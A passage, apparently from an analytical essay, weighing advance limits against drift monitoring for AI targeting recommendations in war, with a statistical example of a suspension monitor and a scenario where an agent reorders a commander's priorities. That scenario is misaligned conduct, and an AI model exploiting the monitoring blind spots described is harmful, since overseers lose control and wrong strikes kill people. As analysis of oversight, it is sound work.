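All these measures rely on the operator to catch errors. Santoro, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, would instead rely on limits set in advance and on watching for system-wide failure. Santoro argues that responsibility would extend to the engineers, buyers and commanders who made the earlier decisions, and that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing.

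Limits take none of the operator's time during the fight, which is an advantage when time is short. A rule against recommending buildings with old records, for example, would have kept the school in Minab off the list. Earlier control can therefore stop individual wrong targets, provided somebody foresaw that kind of error. The limits are hard to write, however. Richard and colleagues note that makers of self-driving cars can list the weather, roads and speeds a car is designed for, but that a battlefield is harder to specify, partly because an enemy is trying to deceive the system.

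Monitoring for system-wide drift works more slowly. Suppose a system's error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, and a monitor suspends it after finding six or more errors in 100 recommendations. The monitor would detect the change about 94% of the time, and would suspend a system still at 2% less than 2% of the time. But the 100 recommendations would contain about ten errors, each of which could lead to a wrong strike if nobody checked the recommendations individually. The calculation assumes that the monitor quickly learns the truth about every strike, and nothing in the Gaza or American reports suggests that this is normal.

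Some failures would not look like drift. In a scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent reorders a commander's priorities, either because new intelligence justifies it or because the agent has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the visible change is the same in both cases. Mistakenly striking one school among 1,000 sound targets would also barely affect an error rate, even though it would kill the people inside.

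The main objection to relying on earlier control alone is that it does not stop an attack on a single wrong target that nobody anticipated when setting the limits. Santoro's doubts about late overrides weaken that objection for a crew with seconds to decide, but not for an analyst who has time to gather more evidence. The monitors also need operators to check individual targets, because rejections with recorded reasons are among the earliest signs that a system is going wrong. Without those checks, the monitors may not learn of a problem until deaths are reported.
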